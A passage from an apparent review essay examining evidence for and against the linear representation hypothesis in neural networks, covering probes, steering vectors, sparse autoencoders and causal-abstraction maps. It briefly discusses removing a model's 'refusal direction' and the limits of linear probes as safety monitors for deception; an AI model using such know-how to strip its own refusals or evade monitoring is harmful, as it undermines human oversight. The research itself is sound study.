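The trained networks don't match this derivation exactly. The scale that Csordás and colleagues fitted differs from dimension to dimension, so a token's vector may change direction slightly as well as shrink from one position to the next. A linear probe could in principle use that change in direction to tell positions apart, but the probe's 1% success rate suggests that it helps little in practice.

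### Does it matter outside small networks?

Lack of room does not fully explain the magnitude code. Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that this code disappears when a network has enough room. A linear code has to keep 270 combinations of token and position apart, while a magnitude code needs only 30 directions. But Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-dimensional networks that did not see their own output while repeating the sequence. These networks solved the task perfectly, and interventions on linear subspaces for pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so 64 dimensions were enough for a linear code.

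The control networks could not use a magnitude code, because peeling requires feeding each output back in. With 48 dimensions, networks without this feedback did not solve the task well, while those with it still got 95% of sequences right. Small networks therefore seem to use the magnitude code when feedback makes it available, even if a linear code would fit, and the largest use linear codes with or without feedback.

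A better defence is that the task, repeating a sequence, differs from what language models do. A magnitude code can return a sequence only in order, which suits repetition but not a language model that may need any stored fact at any time. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can also access the activations of earlier tokens, so they have less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers and concede that they don't know whether the code is useful for realistic tasks. But they argue that large language models also have to store an enormous number of features in relatively few dimensions. That makes a magnitude code in a language model conceivable, but Lee and colleagues' table of known counterexamples does not contain one.

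These defences restrict the hypothesis to certain networks. A single clear exception in any network, however small, refutes a claim about all neural networks, but a claim about large language models has to be judged by evidence from those models.

### Relations that are linear only when they are frequent

Merullo and others did not find linear encodings in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations that are rare in the training data, such as a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues list this result as "representation not found" in their summary of the evidence, instead of naming a nonlinear shape.

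A failed search for a linear encoding is weaker evidence than a magnitude code that researchers can manipulate. The models may store chief executives in a nonlinear form, but they also may not have learned many of them. To refute the strong version, researchers would have to show that no linear encoding works even for companies whose chief executives the model names correctly.

The result is a bigger problem for how people use the weak version. If linearity depends on frequency, finding a direction for a frequent relation gives little reason to expect one for a rare relation, even in the same layer of the same model. A frequency explanation also has to account for known failures of linearity. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the relation between a thing and its part had no shared direction in LLaMA-2, while the relation between a country and its capital did. If things and their parts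 occur together about as often as countries and their capitals, frequency can't explain the difference.

### Directions that change during a conversation

Even a direction that is easy to find can change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell whether the answer supplied with a yes-or-no question was factual. They then inserted a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives reversed answers. On new questions, the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. A probe for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

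The probe may have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on examples with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to track the facts in both. They tested it on a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and on another in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe still read general questions correctly, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but its readings reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Gemma did not need to have written the conversation, since replaying another model's words had a similar effect.

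This is evidence against the strong feature hypothesis, that each direction has one meaning. If the set of texts includes such conversations, it also refutes the claim that this probe reads factuality accurately. The activations could still be sums of directions.

A defender can reply, as in the Othello case, that the researchers named the wrong variable, and that the direction may represent what is true according to the character the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a role-playing explanation themselves, and it fits several details. For example, a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. When the conversation was an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth. The effect was also much weaker when the prompt was clearly a science fiction story.

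To meet the standard that disc ownership met in Othello, someone would have to determine the character's beliefs without the probe, and then predict the probe's readings in new conversations. Steering poses another difficulty, because Lampinen and colleagues report that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. If the direction always meant "true according to this character", we would expect its effect to be more stable, unless later layers combine it with something else that changes.

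### Behaviours that steer unreliably

Steering can fail without any change in the conversation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Earlier work had found that steering changed this model's answers as intended for only some of these behaviours. Even a vector that worked on average could have no effect on a particular question, or the opposite of the intended effect.

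The study found that steering was more reliable when the change in activation from an answer without the behaviour to one with it had a similar direction across training examples. It was also more reliable when the steering direction clearly separated the two kinds of answer. The study concludes that unreliable steering vectors are linear approximations to behaviours that the model often represents nonlinearly.

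The same pattern can also occur in a linear model. Suppose half the examples of a behaviour involve a feature with direction (1, 0), and the other half involve a different feature with direction (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each feature's direction. The training examples would disagree and steering might be unreliable because the researchers had given two linear features one name. They could distinguish the explanations by splitting the examples into groups and fitting a vector to each. If the vectors worked reliably on new examples from their own groups, the behaviour would be a mixture of linear features. If the vectors remained unreliable however the researchers divided the examples, a nonlinear representation would be more plausible.

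The study also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. This is evidence against a behaviour having a unique steering vector, but a single underlying direction could still cause the steering effect. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.7 with that direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

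These results therefore refute the intervention version of the hypothesis for particular behaviours as the researchers defined them. Defenders can reasonably reply that the behaviours should be defined differently, until someone tries other definitions and the hypothesis still fails.

### Curves, clusters and sums

Barez and colleagues cite several more recent studies as evidence that not all representations are linear. None is as hard to reconcile with the hypothesis as the magnitude code, but they rule out some simple ways of using it.

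In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of moving an activation from one answer to another in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, along the curve or in a straight line.

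Steering along the curve moved the model's top answer through the days in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The same happened with months, letters and ages. Overall, straight-line steering took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from its normal outputs as steering along the curve did.

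The geometry of a circle explains the jumps. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, where the activation carries little information about the day. A circle also has no fixed vector for "one day later". The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in almost opposite directions, 154 degrees apart.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the curve, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it through the averages for the days in between. Their reverse experiment is more convincing. They searched for activations that would produce a sequence of normal outputs, without using the curve as a target. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

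These experiments refute the claim that a straight path between two values of a feature passes through the values in between. They do not rule out the multidimensional reply, because if each day has its own angle and intensity is distance from the centre, a point near the centre should give a faint and unreliable reading. The curve also lies inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, but this is not evidence for a linear account of weekdays, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve within that subspace and seven averages always fit into six dimensions.

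A representation's shape can also depend on the question the model is given. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models short texts that linked three people to dates. The activations at the end of the prompt arranged the dates in a circle when the question was which event came first, but in clusters when the question was who was born in spring.

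This is evidence against assigning a date one fixed shape throughout a model. But the activations at the end of the prompt may represent a different feature, the season, which the model has computed from the date. Tiblias and colleagues also chose each shape in advance and looked for a linear projection that reproduces it, so every shape they found lies in a linear subspace. Their definition of the linear representation hypothesis includes multidimensional shapes, yet Barez and colleagues cite their work against the hypothesis.

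To test whether the models use these subspaces, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to them in the first layer. Noise in as few as two dimensions reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the models use the information in those subspaces, but not that they use the circle or the clusters as such, since noise would damage the information whatever its shape.

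Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B is the weakest of these counterexamples, and parts of it support the linear view. They trained linear probes on ordinary addition problems to read the sum's angle on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The probes' directions also steered the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the probes weren't trained on such questions. The directions behaved as a linear account predicts, whether or not the sine and cosine on each circle count as separate features.

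Feucht and colleagues also traced much of the computation of the total to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other. Multiplication is nonlinear, but the hypothesis restricts only how the network stores the inputs and the result, not how it computes the result.

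## Is linearity a finding about networks or an assumption of the method?

Looking for linear structure first is a research strategy, so counterexamples can't refute it as they could a claim about networks. Researchers may choose it because linear tools need little compute, run quickly on large models and give results that people can inspect. The strategy is justified if it is likely to produce useful results.

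Most papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis seem to need only the rule. Lee and colleagues sort papers by eight ways of using the hypothesis, and a paper can appear more than once. Of the 74 entries, 38 use the hypothesis to justify a linear tool, 5 derive theoretical results from it, 20 test it or report evidence about it, and 11 offer theoretical support or criticism. Some of the 38 are critical, such as Engels and colleagues' study of SAE errors, which found some of the most troubling evidence about SAEs.

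Problems start when a paper follows the rule but cites the claim as its reason. Lee and colleagues warn that citing results about other layers or unrelated features can create the illusion that theory supports a choice of tool. They also ask what would be lost if the hypothesis failed for a particular model, layer and feature. A theorem that assumes the hypothesis would no longer apply there. A measurement would still hold, because if adding a vector made a model more polite, it did so however the model represents politeness. But the researchers would have less reason to think a linear tool was the best choice, and a nonlinear tool they never tried might have worked better.

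Researchers can also use linear tools to limit what a probe can learn, without assuming anything about how networks represent information. Hewitt and Manning (2019), whom Lee and colleagues discuss, looked for the grammatical structure of sentences in a model's activations. They allowed their probe only a linear transformation so that it could not learn to parse sentences itself. If such a probe finds the structure, the model must already have done most of the parsing.

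### How linear tools can mislead

Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features, 600 of them as directions and 400 in some other way. Researchers test all 1,000 with linear probes, publish the 600 successes and conclude from the failures that the network doesn't represent the other 400. They would publish the same results if the layer stored only the 600 linear features, so no number of published successes would let us tell the two cases apart.

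The method is not completely circular, because linear tools can fail. A probe for a feature named in advance may do badly, as the probes for disc colour did in Othello, and an SAE may leave part of an activation unexplained. These failures count as evidence against linearity only if someone also tries a nonlinear tool. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which White and others (2021) did this, and their nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. With only a linear probe, they would have underestimated what the model represents.

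A similar problem affects the labels of SAE features. Researchers who inspect only the texts on which a feature is active can measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active (specificity), but not how often the feature is active when the concept is present (sensitivity). In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, a team measured sensitivity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to each of four concepts. The passages contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features did not match their labels perfectly, and the team found some evidence that several features jointly represent a broad topic.

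### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If SAEs reveal what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the model, then trained SAEs on the activations. They also tried two milder versions, one that kept the trained word vectors and one that used the model's weights from before training.

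As a control, they took the trained model and gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so there was nothing consistent for an SAE to find. They scored 100 features from each SAE by having a large language model write a description of each feature and then use that description to judge which marked words activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised networks did relatively worse. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

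The likely explanation matters for the hypothesis itself. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of directions, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$. Multiplying it by any matrix *W*, trained or random, gives

$$Wx = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i),$$

which is again a sum of directions with the same strengths. A language model starts by giving each word in its vocabulary a fixed vector, so "this word is *trainers*" has a direction by design, and random layers can pass it on. The nonlinear steps between the layers complicate the argument, but in simulations by Heap and colleagues, small random networks with ReLUs preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Some linear features may therefore come from the text and the architecture, and would be there without any training.

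One SAE feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" whether it referred to people, simulators or sports shoes. Most features from random networks also responded to only one word or a few. In the trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. The random networks did not produce broad features with accurate descriptions, so such features are better evidence of learning than the average score.

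Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They first called the paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but later changed the title to fault the metrics instead. They also cite two studies that did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated the two in networks with only one layer, and Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The chess result makes sense if random layers mainly pass on information from the input, since a single move doesn't reveal the board position.

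The experiment also does not weaken the causal evidence for SAE features. Removing the Arabic-script feature made a model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The same test would be uninformative on a random network because its predictions are already useless.

### Random directions in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They worked mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. In one version, each feature had a fixed random direction, and training could only change when the feature was active. In another, the weights that detect each feature were random, and the directions were learned. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its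 random starting point.

The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and their features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. They did about as well at editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72), for instance changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for which language Parisians speak.

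However, these directions were much less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore give a soft-frozen direction a cosine with a real feature about 29 times larger than chance would.

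SAEs with completely fixed components did clearly worse on two of these tests. Those with random directions explained 58% of the variance, and those with random detectors explained 60%. Their editing scores were about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. So the learned directions contribute something, but we should compare the 85% of variance explained by an ordinary SAE with 58% rather than with zero.

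One common test did not detect the difference. When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best feature to identify a concept such as sentiment or language, SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as ordinary SAEs (guessing would score 0.50). They suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four standard SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions. Three missed nearly all of the directions. The fourth, which allows exactly the same number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, it recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The linear formula was true of these data by construction, so an SAE's failure to recover directions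 is weak evidence against the hypothesis. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

### What happens without a limit on the tool

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* provides the best defence of assuming linearity. It shows why, if linear tools can find only linear structure, allowing tools that can find any structure doesn't solve the problem.

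*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose a text introduces Juana and Kristi, then continues "Kristi gave a mango to". The next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task computes one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and then picks the other name.

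To test whether a network works this way, researchers choose an alignment map, an invertible function that translates a layer's activation into a new list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to the variable. In an interchange intervention, they replace the variable's numbers with those from another text, translate the result back into an activation and let the network continue. If the other text had the first-named person as the giver, the network should answer "Kristi". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Researchers usually restrict the map to a rotation, so that each variable has its own linear subspace.

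Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, the test always has a perfect solution. For any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map under which every swap gives the right answer. They assume that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. From every layer, each possible answer can be reached by setting the activation to some suitable value.
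4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding.

### Why the proof works

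For example, a network might receive two bits, *a* and *b*, and answer whether they are the same. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Suppose we want to "show" that the network has a variable that stores *a*.

Suppose the map translates the activation for input 1 into the code (1, 1), the activation for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. We assign the first number to the variable and leave the second for everything else. Now we run input 1 but take the variable from input 3, which gives the code (3, 1). This code contains all the information the algorithm needs. The value of *a* comes from input 3, so it is 1, and *b* comes from input 1, so it is 0, which means the answer should be "different". No input produces (3, 1), so we can translate it back into any unused activation that makes the network answer "different".

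We could just as easily support a rival algorithm in which the variable stores *b*. The code (3, 1) would then mean that *b* and *a* are both 0, so we would translate it into an activation that makes the network answer "same". The network is unchanged, and we supplied all the information about which algorithm is correct through the map.

The general proof extends this trick to many layers and variables. Since different inputs have different activations, every number in a code can identify the whole input. There are only countably many codes but uncountably many activations, so an unused activation that gives the required answer is always available.

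### Perfect scores for networks that know nothing

A map of this kind might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task with two names. Their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training.

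These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't solve the task and so violates the fifth assumption. The results must come from the map, which is trained to produce the algorithm's answers and can learn which activations make the random network output the right name.

In a second experiment, a small network detected when two pairs of objects were either both matching or both mismatched. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons (whether each pair matched) were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the first. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps, which were nearly perfect in every layer, so it may not reflect where the network computes the comparisons. Nonlinear maps also scored over 80% on random networks, where guessing gives 50%.

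The nonlinear maps did not always succeed. For one algorithm, which copies the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the nonlinear ones were too small. On the names task, a map trained with one set of names did badly on other names.

### Is linear the right limit?

A causal claim is testable only if the map is limited in some way, but the theorem doesn't establish which limit to choose. Sutter and colleagues found one result that seems to favour linearity. On the names task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only after full training. The eight-layer maps scored about the same throughout training. We can't learn what training has produced from a test that gives random and trained networks the same score, so the linear map is the better instrument on this measure. Sutter and colleagues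 write that the result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the step.

Their caution was justified, because nonlinear maps with only one or two layers also reached perfect accuracy only as training advanced, so they too could distinguish a trained model from a random one. This favours simple maps in general, of which linear maps are just the simplest. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

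Another way to limit the map, without banning nonlinear ones, is to require it to work on new kinds of input. This would have exposed the map that failed on unfamiliar names. Lee and colleagues also describe proposals from an older debate about probes, which are to report a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or to measure how much data it needs to become accurate. These results would show how easy the information is to extract, with linear probes at one end of the scale.

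A third option is to specify the nonlinear code in advance. Csordás and colleagues did this for the recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude. Their intervention was far more constrained than an arbitrary invertible function, and it could fail, as it usually did when they simplified its formula. The dilemma therefore applies to unrestricted nonlinear maps and is no reason to dismiss a counterexample described this precisely.

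### How to judge a working assumption

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah wrote that "imperfect theories and frames can still be productive", and that it may take a long time to find the right way of thinking about representations. This is a reasonable defence of the research rule, provided we can tell whether the rule is productive.

The number of features with plausible labels is a poor measure, because random networks also yield such features. Findings confirmed by another method are a better measure. The best example is still Othello, where Li and colleagues already had an accurate nonlinear probe. Someone with no preference for linear codes could have stopped there, but Nanda kept looking for a linear code, and disc ownership then explained other parts of the network.

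The rule also has to let researchers give up on a linear hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues began with two, and found the magnitude code only because they accepted that both had failed in the smallest networks, rather than blaming interference or continuing to redefine the features.

Researchers are less likely to notice what linear tools miss when the tools seem to work. A researcher satisfied with the very accurate linear probe for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count would have had no reason to look for the curve, or for the attention heads that use it. Assuming linearity would have left that mechanism unexplained, and the probe's score would not have shown that anything was missing.

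How much this matters depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which develops safety interventions and judges them on test tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. A team that uses a linear probe to flag dangerous requests can measure how many the probe misses. If it misses few enough, including on new kinds of request, the team doesn't need to know whether the model also stores the information in another form. Certifying that a model contains no deceptive mechanism does require knowing this. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

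Physicists often treat the force on a pendulum as proportional to its angle. The error is about 0.5% at 10 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees, so they know when to stop using the approximation. Interpretability researchers have no comparable guide to which features, in which layers, are close enough to linear. Only one of the 74 entries in Lee and colleagues' survey is an empirical study of when the hypothesis holds. In that study, Merullo and others look at frequent and rare relations.

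## What observation would refute each version?

Most versions of the hypothesis are hard to refute because they leave a term such as "feature" or "some" unspecified. Lee and colleagues propose solving this by restating the hypothesis for one feature at a time.

### A local restatement

Their restatement starts by fixing a model *M*, a layer *l*, a distribution of inputs *D* and a feature *f*. The feature needs a rule $y_f(x)$ that gives its correct value for each input *x*, a loss $\ell_f$ that measures how wrong a reading is, and a tolerance ε. If *h*(*x*) is the activation of model *M* at layer *l*, the feature is linearly represented there when some weights *W* and constant *b* satisfy

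$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell_f\big(W h(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \leq \varepsilon.$$

The formula means that some linear readout of this layer predicts the feature with an average error within the agreed tolerance over the agreed inputs. For a yes-or-no feature, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a tolerance of 0.05 means at least 95% accuracy. Linear accessibility, as Garg and colleagues define it, is stricter because it limits the error on every text. A probe that is badly wrong on 4% of texts can satisfy the formula but not their definition.

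Researchers test separately whether the model uses the feature. They choose an intervention in advance, such as adding a vector to the activation. If the model's output then changes as it would with a different value of the feature, the model uses the feature.

The formula needs some additions before it can serve as a test. If a feature is present in only 3% of texts, a probe that always answers "absent" has an error of 3%, which passes if the tolerance is 5%. Researchers have to balance the inputs or choose a loss that penalises such a probe. They also have to measure the error on new texts, so that the probe can't pass by fitting arbitrary labels.

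The definition also requires a test of use only for features that have already passed the linear test. Researchers looking for a counterexample to the strong version, such as a magnitude code, have to test for linearity and use independently.

The restatement makes the hypothesis less general. A model with 32 layers and a million features yields 32 million local claims for each distribution of inputs, and another such model adds as many again. None of these claims implies another. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain why a feature is linear for some combinations of model, layer and data but not for others.

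A general claim can be tested if it states how many local claims should hold. Suppose someone claims that at least 90% of the features on a published list are linear at a given layer. Researchers could test 50 features drawn at random from the list. If the claim were true, ten or more would fail in at most about 2.5% of such samples, so ten failures would be good evidence against it. The list has to be one that was compiled without looking for linear features.

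### Which changes of coordinates are allowed?

After fixing the model and layer, we still have to decide which properties of the numbers matter. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that anyone making a claim about a representation must also specify which changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. Rotating the axes preserves lengths and angles. Stretching them all equally preserves angles but not lengths, and stretching them unequally preserves neither but keeps straight lines straight.

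As with the word vectors in the last layer, some of these changes don't affect what the model computes. An attention head compares two positions in a text by taking the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. In ordinary attention, we can double the first entry of every key and halve the first entry of every query, and all the dot products stay the same. But the orthogonal keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. The function that the model computes therefore doesn't determine whether two features have orthogonal directions among the keys. This change doesn't affect the main activation passed from layer to layer, where researchers usually apply probes, so it doesn't rule out claims about angles there.

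The same change affects a probe differently from a displacement, which is the difference between two activations. Suppose the displacement and the probe for a feature of the keys are both (1, 1). After we double the first entry, the displacement is (2, 1), but the probe must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8. In general, if we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix *A*, a displacement *v* becomes *Av* and a probe *w* becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Researchers who use probe weights as a steering vector, or compare the two by their cosine, therefore rely on a particular choice of coordinates.

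Arditi and others studied refusal in language models by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to activations has an effect that depends on its length, while removing the activations' component along it depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions changed refusals as intended, and Arditi and others reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* uses this work as its main example and objects that the conclusion is stronger than either result establishes.

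The two results together are still more informative than either alone. If a model had two refusal directions, either of which was sufficient, adding one would cause refusals but removing it would not prevent them. The claim of a single direction could have failed in this way but didn't, which is easier to see when the two claims are stated separately.

Training produces one particular set of weights, so its angles and lengths are facts about the model that people actually use. The paper accepts this objection but replies that such facts may hold only for that training run, until someone shows that they recur in others. The requirement also matters for tests. An invertible change of coordinates does not affect whether an accurate linear probe exists, because the probe's weights can compensate. It can affect whether training finds that probe, because training usually penalises large weights.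 It also affects an SAE, which minimises the length of the reconstruction error.

### Tests against chance

A few studies have tested linearity statistically, by comparing it with chance. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether features combine by addition. They took 2,458 sentences labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre", and averaged the vectors of sentences with the same combination of concepts. Then they left out each of the 90 combinations in turn, used the rest to fit a vector for each concept, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts.

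For SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the correct average was among the five closest to the prediction in 59% of cases. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the labels, the figure fell to 4%. The difference is far too large to be chance, but 41% of the predictions still missed. For word vectors built from roots and suffixes, the prediction also beat every shuffled version, although its average cosine with the true vector was only 0.44. A strictly additive account would have failed both tests if someone had set a tolerance for error. They point out that the labels may be incomplete, so the failures do not show that the representation is nonlinear.

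Their results for BERT, an older language model, also show why shuffling labels is not a sufficient control. The correct average was among the closest five in 44% of cases before training and in 48% after two million training steps. By this measure, almost all the additive structure was there before training, probably because sentences on the same subject share words. The cosine scores, however, showed no advantage over shuffled labels before training and a clear one afterwards.

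Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that an ideally trained classifier recovers the variables behind its data up to a linear transformation, provided that the data form clusters of a certain shape. They tested the resulting prediction by training linear probes on two image classifiers to read properties that people had labelled in photographs. Most probes did significantly better than the 50% expected by chance, after a correction for 85 comparisons. A few properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, could also be read from the raw pixels or an untrained network.

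With 10,000 test images, 52% accuracy would be enough to pass such a test. A failure would not have refuted the theorem either, because real photographs may not form the clusters the theorem requires and real training may not reach the ideal it assumes. In simulations whose data met the assumptions, linear readouts usually explained over 97% of the variance, but only 65.5% when the clusters were very tight.

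The result of a comparison with an untrained network can depend on how researchers fit the probe. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* tested the image model DINOv3 on computer-drawn scenes. Linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals for the trained model and 33% for an untrained copy. When the researchers chose the penalty on large weights separately for the untrained copy, its score doubled to 66%.

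The paper also recommends predicting the activations from the feature, rather than the feature from the activations. The positions explained only 18% of the variance in DINOv3's activations, compared with 2% in the untrained copy. This is evidence that positions don't dominate the layer, but no version of the hypothesis discussed so far requires a feature to dominate.

### When a failed test has several suspects

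The most negative statistical result comes from Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, which tested the prediction that, if steering vectors encode concepts, breaking them down with an SAE should recover the SAE's features for those concepts more often than chance would. The test covered 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google. In all 20 combinations of method and layer, the right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which was not significantly better than chance.

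Shukla presents this as a falsifiable test of the linear representation hypothesis. But the prediction depends on at least four assumptions besides linearity:

- *L*: the model represents the concept as a direction.
- *A*₁: the steering vector points mostly along that direction.
- *A*₂: the SAE has learned that direction as a single feature.
- *A*₃: the researchers have matched the concept to the correct SAE feature.
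- *A*₄: the SAE can break down a steering vector, although it was trained on activations.

The failed prediction shows that at least one of the five assumptions is false, but it need not be *L*. If every concept were perfectly linear and each of the other four assumptions held independently for a quarter of the concepts, recovery would be 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

There is independent evidence against *A*₁. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, argue that varied training examples add irrelevant features to a steering vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the differences between activations as mixtures of several overlapping concepts. Suppose a vector contains the intended concept at strength 0.3 and 20 formatting features at strength 0.4 each. The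 concept will not be among the top 20 by strength, even though everything in the example is linear. Shukla found that where steering vectors did seem to match SAE features, most of those features were for formatting and syntax.

A vector that steers a model successfully may also be specific to one kind of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. A concept's vector from open-ended questions was nearly orthogonal to its vector from multiple-choice questions. In Shukla's experiments, the vectors with the largest effect on behaviour were almost orthogonal to the SAE features for their concepts. These results are good evidence that successful steering is not enough to infer that one has found the concept's direction.

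A positive control would help show whether a failure comes from the procedure or from the assumption of linearity. Researchers could add a known direction to the activations for half of their texts, train a new SAE on the result, make a steering vector for the planted concept and see whether the procedure recovers it. If it did not, the procedure could not detect linearity even where it was known to exist. If the procedure reliably recovered planted concepts but almost never real ones, nonlinearity would become a more likely explanation for the failures.

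### Predicting what a sparse autoencoder should find

Assumption *A*₂ can be tested separately if a theory predicts which features an SAE should learn. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of a few directions from one large dictionary. It proves that, under certain conditions, SAEs of increasing size recover more and more of this dictionary, starting with its most common features. By analogy, someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day could invent a single word for the pair, but would then have trouble describing a tree on its own. Separate words are more useful, and remain so as the vocabulary grows.

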